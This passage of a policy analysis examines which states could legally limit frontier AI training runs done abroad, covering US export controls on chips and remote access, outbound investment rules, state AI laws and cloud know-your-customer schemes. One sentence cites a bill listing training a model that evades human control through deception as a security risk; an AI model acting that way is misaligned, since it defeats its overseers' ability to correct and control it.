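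American nuclear law also covers companies. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to "directly or indirectly engage or participate" in producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium, outside the United States without authorisation. Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations sets out who needs authorisation and for what. The department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rules apply to technology transfers and assistance, whether given in the United States or abroad. Assistance includes training and consulting, so an engineer can break the law without shipping anything.

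Part 810 deals with subsidiaries in a single sentence, which makes people under American jurisdiction "responsible for their foreign licensees, contractors, or subsidiaries" to the extent that they control what those companies do, according to the text on CustomsMobile. This rule would suit rented computing well because it covers contractors as well as companies the parent owns.

The first criminal prosecution under Part 810 ended in 2017, when a court sentenced Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, to two years in prison. Ho had recruited experts in the United States to help a Chinese state-owned power company without the Energy Department's permission. The reactor work was in China, but the FBI could arrest Ho in Atlanta.

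### American engineers in China

Washington put a similar restriction on chip engineers in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* required "US persons" to get a licence to "support" the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. "US persons" covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law and anyone in the United States. Support includes delivering or servicing equipment, even if none of it came from the United States. *US Drops New Export Controls*, a guide to the rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called the restriction "immense".

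Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, all of whom now had to consider whether their jobs were legal. The government did not have to prosecute anyone to get this result, because its rule was sudden and vague and few engineers or employers wanted to test it.

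The rule probably went further than necessary. ASML could replace its American technicians with Dutch ones, so the restriction changed who serviced some machines without stopping the work. In October 2023 the Bureau exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

The same section of the regulations, 15 CFR 744.6, already covers some AI training. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that US persons may need a licence for work that could help train a model for a company headquartered in China, if they know the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is the nearest thing in American law to a nationality-based control on training abroad, but it depends on the model's purpose and the customer's location, so an American company that trains a very large chatbot in Malaysia needs no such licence.

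### The outbound investment rule

An American rule on investment in China comes closer to a training limit because its thresholds are set in FLOP, the number of operations used to train a model. Under Part 850 of the Treasury's regulations, in force since January 2025, a US person may not invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. For a system above 10^23, the investor must notify the Treasury. The rule also prohibits investment in some systems because of their intended use, however many operations their training took. The 50,000 chips in the example would pass 10^25 operations on the sixth day.

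Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) explains that the outbound investment rule covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Actions of a controlled foreign entity*, a US person must also "take all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by a foreign company it controls that would be illegal for the US person. In judging whether a parent has done enough, the Treasury considers factors such as the parent's agreements with the subsidiary, its use of its shareholder rights, and its training and audits. The subsidiary remains a national of the host state, and the parent must use its ordinary powers as owner to prevent such deals.

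The thresholds may soon disappear. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025, and the Treasury proposed new regulations on 22 October 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that they would prohibit investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system", the proposal's new name for an AI system. Comments are due on 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rule remains in force until then, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).

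Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify advanced models. A training limit can't drop its number in the same way, because without one it would ban all training. But Part 850's threshold of 10^25 lasted less than two years before the Treasury proposed to drop it, which suggests that a treaty would need a quick way to revise its figure.

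The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications under the outbound rule in 21 months. The new statute authorises $150 million a year for the programme for two years. Baker McKenzie note that the committee that screens foreign investment into the United States had about $45 million in 2025. A home state supervising its developers' foreign training would have far fewer companies to watch, but it would need more technical staff.

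### Whether frontier-AI laws reach runs abroad

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not mention where the computers are. The main duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a developer can't avoid them by putting a small subsidiary in charge. But SB 53 is a transparency law, which requires a large Californian developer to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A developer that did all this could complete the example run in Malaysia without breaking the law.

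The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was more explicit about territory, covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It would cover a model trained in Malaysia once New Yorkers began to use it, but might never cover one that the company kept in a laboratory elsewhere. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

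In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not deploy such a model in "interstate or foreign commerce" until they complied with the programme. They would also have to give the department information about the training on request. Like the state laws, the bill would not stop developers from training the model. It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

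Chinese law matters more for most of the known offshore training runs. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that has not led to such a service. So a Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia and sell it only to foreigners without falling under these rules.

Even a federal law that did limit training might not apply abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute covers only conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who bought shares in an Australian bank on an Australian exchange sued in the United States because the alleged fraud began at the bank's mortgage company in Florida. The Supreme Court held that the main anti-fraud provision of American securities law did not cover their purchases. It also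 held that a general reference to foreign commerce was not enough to overcome the presumption, which is a problem for bills that make the same kind of reference, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's. Within a month, Congress passed a provision meant to let the government bring some such cases.

The Supreme Court set out the two-step test in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A court first asks whether the statute clearly applies abroad. If not, it asks whether the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the United States.

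Suppose Congress prohibited anyone from training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The text does not mention conduct abroad, so it fails the first step. At the second step, the developer would argue that the law focuses on computation, which happened in Malaysia. If Congress instead prohibited *directing* such a run, an order from an office in California would be conduct in the United States. The surest solution is to add "in the United States or abroad", because the presumption is a rule for reading statutes and Congress can overcome it with explicit wording.

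### A model clause

A home state could combine the best parts of these laws in a short provision:

> 1. No national of this state may carry out or direct a training run above the training limit, in this state or abroad.
> 2. A company that is a national of this state must ensure that no entity it controls carries out such a run.
> 3. A company is a national of this state if it is incorporated here or if its senior managers run it mainly from here. It controls an entity if it holds at least half the votes, appoints most of the board, or can in practice decide which models the entity trains.
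> 4. The size of a run includes all computation that the company and the entities it controls have already used on the same model, in any country.
> 5. A company must notify the regulator 30 days before it or an entity it controls starts a run that the company expects to exceed a tenth of the limit. It must then report the running total every week, and end the run if the regulator orders it to.

In the common example, the parent is a national of the home state but the subsidiary is not, so the second paragraph makes the parent responsible for the subsidiary. The parent has to give notice a month before the chips are first used, and if it discloses a planned run of 2×10^26 FLOP, the regulator can forbid the run in advance.

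The parent might instead declare a run of 9×10^25 FLOP, just under the limit, and let it continue past that size. The 50,000 chips perform about 1.2×10^25 FLOP a week, so the eighth weekly report, on day 56, would show 9.6×10^25. This would exceed the declared size, and the regulator would have between two and three days to stop the run before it crossed the limit. The parent could comply quickly by withdrawing its engineers' access to the cluster. If the subsidiary's local directors refused, the parent could replace them, though that might take too long.

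Freezing the parent's money might not help much by then. The subsidiary may have paid in advance, as Apex did, and the provider can then keep the machines running. A fine has to be large enough to deter the company from starting the run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $280 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a developer could treat as a small added cost.

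The second paragraph is stricter than the outbound rule because, under the word "ensure", a parent could not defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable steps. That seems fair for a subsidiary the parent owns outright. It would be harsh on a company with half the votes in a joint venture whose other partner insisted on continuing, and a legislature might want to keep the outbound rule's softer wording for those cases.

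The last part of the control test is meant for arrangements like the Malaysian company in Huang and Lin's account. A share register might not link that company to the developer, but the engineers who arrived with the training data would. The fourth paragraph covers a run split between two hosts, but it would not cover a developer that bought a half-trained model from an unrelated company.

The clause depends most on honest reports. The home regulator can't inspect the data centre without the host's consent, and a parent willing to break the limit may also falsify the weekly totals. The regulator could require the parent to rent only from providers that agree by contract to send the regulator their billing records, and it could reward employees who expose false totals. But a host that checked the declared jobs on site would provide much better evidence than either.

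### Moving to another nationality

The obvious objection is that a developer facing a strict limit will move. Companies do change nationality for tax reasons. Johannes Voget, in *Relocation of Headquarters and International Taxation* (2011), found that about 6 per cent of multinationals had moved their headquarters abroad over roughly a decade. He estimated that a ten-percentage-point rise in the tax on bringing foreign profits home would increase moves by more than a third.

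Many of the American moves took place mainly on paper. In a corporate inversion, an American company merges with a smaller foreign one, and its shareholders receive shares in a new foreign parent. The medical-device maker Medtronic became Irish in this way in 2015 but kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. Under a law Congress passed in 2004, the new parent still counts as American for tax purposes if the American company's former shareholders own at least 80 per cent of it. When the Treasury tightened the rules further in April 2016, Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with the Irish company Allergan within two days.

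The model clause would cover a move like Medtronic's, because the managers would still run the company from the home state. To escape it, a developer would have to move its leadership and probably many of its researchers. That is expensive, but a training limit could cost a frontier developer much more than a higher tax rate would, so the tax figures may understate how many developers would leave.

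Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, released a popular AI agent in March 2025, then moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and dismissed most of its staff in China. After Manus became Singaporean, the US Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark, according to Rhodium Group. The Treasury has therefore proposed rules based on where a company does most of its business, whatever its formal headquarters, and on whether a Chinese person can direct its management.

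Beijing's response was much more forceful. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said the next month that it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China, and in April China's economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition.

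The Manus case shows that a former home state can retain power over a company that has left, although it is not evidence about frontier training, because Manus had built its agent on other companies' models. China relied on the technology's origin and the founders' presence on its territory. A state that wanted to discourage developers from leaving could similarly require a licence to take model weights or training code abroad. It would have much less power over a company whose founders had set it up elsewhere from the start.

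Commenters on the American investment rule raised a related concern that foreign rivals would take the business Americans had to give up. In its reply, the U.S. Treasury (2024) promised to work with allies on similar restrictions. A training treaty would need the same kind of cooperation, because a developer may escape the limit by moving to a state outside the treaty, though not by moving to another member state.

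Individuals can also change nationality. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen when the 2022 restrictions took effect, but the company's report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. The change is legally simpler for Chinese engineers who settle abroad, because China withdraws their citizenship automatically when they acquire another. Naturalization still takes time, and Singapore normally expects an adult applicant to have been a permanent resident for two years, six times as long as the example run.

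## The view that the state controlling the chips should decide who uses them

A developer can avoid a strict host state's rules by renting computers elsewhere, and a strict home state's rules by moving its headquarters. But it still needs thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can supply. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the best ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of these, using machines that only ASML builds. Supporters of product-based jurisdiction therefore want the rules to apply to the chips wherever they are used. The United States already requires licences for many foreign sales, and it can make a licence depend on who will use the chips and what for.

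A licence condition on chip sales could cover training runs that neither the host state nor the home state restricts. Suppose the United States allowed sales only to buyers who agreed not to host any run above 10^26 FLOP. In the common example, the cloud provider would have had to accept that condition before installing its 50,000 H100s. If it let the run continue past day 59, it would risk losing access to newer chips, even if the host state had never joined the treaty and the parent company had moved to a country outside it.

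No American rule sets such a limit today, but some licences already carry conditions about remote use. In January 2026 the United States agreed to consider licences to export certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants to list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The buyer must screen its customers for unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States.

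### How American control follows a chip

If export controls ended at the first border, a buyer in Singapore could send the goods on to China. American regulations therefore also cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's user or use within a foreign country. A chip can undergo an in-country transfer without being moved, which matters a great deal for rented computing.

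These rules apply easily to goods made in America, but TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan. The United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods on two grounds. First, a foreign product usually comes under American rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. Lawyers call a smaller share *de minimis*. Second, the foreign direct product rule covers some products because of how they were made, so even a product with no American parts can need an American licence.

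For an H100 on its way to a data centre in Malaysia, the direct product rule works in four steps:

1. The chip must come from listed American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. TSMC's factories use American machines, so the H100 qualifies.
2. The chip must be powerful enough to appear on the American control list. The H100 has more than three times the computing power that puts a chip on the list.
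3. The chip must be going to a covered destination. For AI chips this now means anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm.
4. Once the chip meets these tests, American regulations apply to it. Whether a particular sale needs a licence then depends on the destination, the user and the use.

The rule's power became clear in May 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to chips that foreign factories made to designs by the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, then its second-largest customer, and sent it the last chips that September, although neither company was American. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives that fell under the same rule.

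Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a later Bureau rule that added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, to the control list. The rule also brought more foreign-made items under American jurisdiction. South Korean companies make most of this memory, so even a chip designer with no American customers may depend on a supplier that follows American rules.

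The United States can't enforce these rules inside Taiwan by itself. Foreign companies mostly obey anyway because they need American software, parts and customers, and the Bureau can cut them off by adding them to its blacklist, the Entity List.

The basis in international law is weaker. A sale from California has a clear territorial link to the United States, but a Malaysian company that rents its chips to a Chinese one is dealing with another foreigner outside American territory. Washington can argue that the Malaysian company accepted the conditions when it bought the chips, and it can invoke the protective principle if the Chinese company might train a model for military use. European governments rejected similar arguments in a 1982 dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline.

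### Why renting needed no licence

The gap for rented computers goes back to a 2008 enquiry about companies that stored data or ran programs for customers. On 13 January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in an advisory opinion, a letter interpreting its rules. It concluded that providing computing capacity, which gave customers the results of a computation without moving the computer, was not subject to the export regulations. DeButts (2014) explains that this held as long as the provider did not export controlled software or technology.

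A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with foreign staff who ran cloud systems. The third, on 13 November 2014, dealt with online shops whose customers used software without downloading it, and BIS (2014) kept to its earlier position. As a result, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), before November 2026 a data centre could give remote access to users in a country to which it would have needed a licence to ship the same chips.

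This became a serious gap when the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, which had been on the Entity List since 2019, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Since November 2023, the Bureau has required an American licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary could not buy restricted chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a company such as Megaspeed. This gave Chinese developers a strong reason to rent chips rather than buy them.

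The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. It also controlled exports of model weights (a trained model's parameters) if the developer kept them secret and had used more than 10^26 operations in training. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) summarises both parts.

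The control on weights could have affected training on rented computers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud providers that helped companies from most countries train models covered by the control. The customer would probably want to take the finished weights home, and if it did so without a licence, the provider might have "aided and abetted" the violation. This came closer to limiting training than anything else in American export law, although it restricted exports of the model and not the computation.

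The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. That left the treatment of rented computers unclear for another eighteen months. BIS (2026) repeated in guidance of 31 May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences to receive chips, but added that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations did not have to stop ongoing use.

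By then Chinese companies were probably renting on a very large scale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that they may have had remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If so, renting would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

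### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress proposed to close the gap by giving the Bureau explicit authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill tracker. The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and it went to the same committee. The Senate has not voted on either bill, and both will lapse if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

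Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the House text, which covers access by a foreign person through a network connection, including the internet. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower, covering access by a "foreign person of concern", which includes any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also requires the Secretary of Commerce to determine that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk" to American security or foreign policy. The authority would expire after ten years.

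The Senate bill's examples of such risks include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to build and training one that evades human control through deception. A treaty limiting training might have similar aims, but the bill would apply them only to companies tied to a few rival states.

The Senate's wording also has two gaps. It covers only infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent the machines and run their own software. IAPS points out that a developer could instead train its model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies more of the software, and recommends covering platforms too. The definition also requires the user to be somewhere "other than where the item is physically located". Read literally, it would not cover the four engineers in Huang and Lin's account while they worked inside the Malaysian data centre.

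The House text has the opposite problem. IAPS thinks it would extend to software as a service, in which customers use a finished program over the internet. The Bureau could then control foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS does not oppose this but urges Congress to set careful limits if it wants to grant this power.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau went ahead without the Act, releasing a 132-page interim final rule on 16 November 2026 and relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect three days later, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. According to the Bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

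The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts.

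Whether a customer is covered depends on where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Apex, a Singaporean company, is therefore covered because it belongs to Alibaba. The test also includes indirect access and computing supplied "for" a Chinese company, so a developer can't avoid the rule just by renting through an intermediary.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, applies the restriction to data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies from embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway could therefore need a licence because of a customer in Beijing. Johnson instead describes the restriction as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

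The volume counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of chip computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must count data centres together if they share resources, balance work and copy data among themselves as a single system. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked data centres.

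The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian data centre buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks and a year later rents them all to ByteDance, it needs a licence for the change, even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster add that this applies to whoever has the chips at that point, including someone who took no part in the original sale. A licence is still needed if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the *de minimis* exception does not apply.

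Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The Bureau will decide applications case by case, so the rule does not automatically end these contracts.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, are exempt because the Bureau considers them less dangerous. But ByteDance could use the same rented chips to recommend videos one week and train a chatbot the next. Enforcing the exemption requires knowing what the chips are computing, which is hard for inspectors to determine even inside a data centre.

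A separate provision requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence, but exporters must report the shipments, monthly according to Stan. Microsoft could therefore continue to equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one.

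The Bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. The United States may restrict imports from their countries, require more licences for chips or give the countries a worse status in the export control system. It may also add companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List. Singapore responded that it does not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other states' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026).

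### How much training the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the result is almost the same. The threshold equals about 95 servers. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the chips together perform about 3×10^17 operations a second. They would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and about ten and a half years to reach 10^26, the limit in the common example.

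| Cluster | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 10.6 years |
| The 300 servers rented in Malaysia, assuming H100s | 38 million | 3 | 3.3 years |
| The common example's 50,000 H100s | 791 million | 66 | 59 days |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s | 1.4 billion | 120 | 32 days |

The threshold is low enough to cover all the large rental deals that reporters have described, but it still leaves room for useful training. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which compute as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. With 758 such chips, that would take about five months. A frontier run in 2026 needs far more computing power, but a developer could do many smaller experiments below the threshold.

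The threshold is stricter for newer chips because, when a chip has different TPP values for different kinds of arithmetic, the highest one counts. Nvidia's B300, the chip in GB300 systems, is especially fast in 4-bit arithmetic and has a TPP of about 60,000. It therefore takes only 200 of them, fewer than three standard racks, to reach the threshold. For training in 16-bit arithmetic, those 200 chips are only about two-thirds as fast as 758 H100s.

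The threshold could not replace a training limit, because it measures how fast a customer can compute, while a training limit caps the total. Given enough time, a customer could exceed the limit without ever crossing the threshold. Renting from ten unrelated providers, with each rental just below the threshold, would let a customer reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over a year if the clusters worked together efficiently. If the developer connected the clusters itself, it might be hard to prove that any provider knew they were linked.

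### The dispute over access alone

The Bureau calls its new control a "logical extension" of the rule on sales to Chinese-owned companies. Supporters reasonably argue that it makes little sense to require a licence only for buying a chip, since a developer that rents one for three years can do much the same training as one that buys it.

The legal basis is less secure. The 2009 opinion treated computing capacity as a service outside the regulations. The new rule does not explicitly reject that position, but attaches the licence requirement to the chips a provider uses to supply the service. Wiley Rein conclude that the rule does not "entirely upend" the Bureau's earlier view but narrows it considerably.

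The Bureau's position is strongest for new shipments, which are clearly exports or re-exports. It is also fairly strong when a data centre takes on its first Chinese customer, since the regulations define a change of use or user as a transfer. An operator could reply that it is still the user of its own chips and that its customers only receive a service. The Bureau's position is weakest when a data centre has served Chinese companies since it opened, because nothing has changed that could count as a transfer.

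The penalty for missing the 90-day deadline seems to reflect this. Under the rule, data centres that carry on without a licence "face future export restrictions", which threatens their next order of chips, where the Bureau's authority is strongest. Morrison Foerster also call some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". Operators can point to the guidance from May, which allowed ongoing use if they otherwise followed the regulations.

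Even groups that favour tighter controls have doubted that the Bureau has enough authority. Before the November rule, IAPS argued that the Remote Access Security Act was needed because the Bureau's opinions since 2009 had treated cloud services as outside its control. The brief also discusses a letter in which the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two of its models or releasing them to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models. It is still unclear whether existing law covers remote use of a model when nobody receives a copy.

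A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency, so a company might have to wait until the government tried to punish it before it could contest a decision in court. Few cloud providers would risk their supply of Nvidia chips to get a ruling.

The rule also appears to leave out computers inside the United States, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers to overseas data centres. A Chinese developer that rented a chip in a Virginia data centre over the internet would still be relying on the 2009 opinion. The Remote Access Security Act would cover this case, which is a good reason to pass it even though the November rule is in force.

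### Companies that the chip state leaves alone

If the parent company in the common example were Chinese, the November rule would require the provider to get a licence long before the run reached its limit, and the United States could refuse to grant one. If the parent were American, the provider could rent it all 50,000 chips without a licence under the new section. The company could train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP, or any other amount of compute, without violating the rule.

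The same is true of a French, Japanese or Indian developer using a data centre in Norway. The United States decides which foreign companies may use large numbers of American chips, but the rule doesn't require any state to restrain its own companies. It also has no safety test that a Chinese developer could pass to get the same access as an American one.

A treaty could instead require the United States, as the state controlling the chips, to put the same training limit in every chip licence, including for sales to American companies. But the United States is also home to most frontier developers, so other members would have to trust it to enforce the limit as strictly against its own firms as against their competitors. Export licences would not cover an American company that trained in the United States, so other states would want independent evidence that the limit was being kept there.

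They would also have reason to worry about sudden changes in American policy. In less than two years, Washington adopted a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, opened the way for H200 sales to China and then restricted what Chinese companies could rent in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that H200 sales create enforcement problems and give China more high-end chips for frontier models. A country that had accepted a strict training limit might find that its rival could now buy enough chips to exceed that limit.

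### Chips from other suppliers

Product-based control depends on developers having no good alternative to American technology, and companies have found ways around earlier controls. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 rules did not fully account for how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. The rules also relied too heavily on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon designed versions of its chips with slower connections for China, including the H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3.

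China's own chips have improved too. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Smaller numbers mean more advanced production, and the United States had tried to use export controls to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors could violate American export rules because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or produce them. The direct product rule can therefore legally cover a Chinese chip, but the United States can't threaten to cut off a supply it doesn't control.

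Chinese developers were still rushing to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad in November 2026, despite the cost and legal risk, which suggests that the alternatives are not yet good enough. Supporters can also point out that American and allied controls on chipmaking machines limit how many advanced chips China can produce. Control of the chips therefore gives a state valuable power today, though each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. If Huawei could one day supply a data centre with the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, the threat of losing Nvidia's next shipment would no longer stop the training run in the example.

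## The view that cloud providers should check who is training what

Supporters of this view want the law to require cloud providers to check who is training what, much as banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. A provider learns about a rented training run before any government does, because its sales staff negotiate the contract, its billing system counts the hours, and its engineers decide which machines can exchange data. It can also stop the run at once, regardless of who made the chips.

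Microsoft proposed know-your-customer duties for AI in 2023. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how the US government could introduce them. Their main argument is that a cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut it off at any time, while an exporter can't take a chip back or control its use once it has left the country. They therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, expecting that Chinese customers would find computing elsewhere, where the United States could not see what they did with it.

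In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues went further and asked providers to check what customers are running and to stop them if necessary. Their proposal also covers domestic customers, because an American developer can create the same risks as a foreign one. A scheme that enforced a training limit would have to cover them too.

### The scheme step by step

The scheme starts with a threshold in FLOP, set high enough that it doesn't affect ordinary customers. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. They would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expect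 few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, since anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance.

A customer above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and give their nationalities and identity numbers. The provider would compare this information with company registers and sanctions lists, and look into anyone the customer sublets the computers to. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues would have providers commission an intelligence report on the owners, as banks sometimes do.

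The customer would then say what it wanted the computers for. The provider would record the chips and hours used, and watch for signs that the stated purpose was false. If a customer said it was using the chips to answer users' questions with a finished model, for instance, heavy traffic between the machines might suggest that it was training a new one.

Egan and Heim would have providers report any customer that fits a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Many of their warning signs concern links to particular countries, but two could apply to any developer: unclear funding, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. *Governing Through the Cloud* offers a narrower option, in which providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Providers would then disclose less confidential information, but their staff would have more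 to decide.

Finally, the provider could refuse to start a large job until the customer proved that it had notified the government or obtained a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares such checks to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying its staff. If a problem arose later, the provider could slow the job, take away some of the chips or close the account. Providers already take such steps against customers who break their terms of service. According to Heim and colleagues, the United States would need new legislation to require them for training runs.

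### What each state would learn about the example run

In the common example, the subsidiary orders about 140 million chip-hours, twice what it would need to reach the treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP. The provider therefore has good reason to ask questions before signing the contract.

The size of the order doesn't prove that the customer plans to break the limit, though. Egan and Heim note that a developer can use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run takes, because it also runs experiments. A developer planning a lawful run of between 5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP might order just as many hours.

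The provider would get its 50 per cent warning on day 30 of the run and its 80 per cent warning on day 47. It would then have about twelve days to find out what the customer was doing before the total passed the limit. That is plenty of time for a company that can close an account in minutes, but not for governments that have to pass a request through their foreign ministries.

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for American providers reporting to the American government. If other states copied it, the provider in the example would report the run to its own government, which is neither the home state nor the host state. The table shows what each party could find out if governments did not share these reports.

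| Fact | Provider | Host state | Home state |
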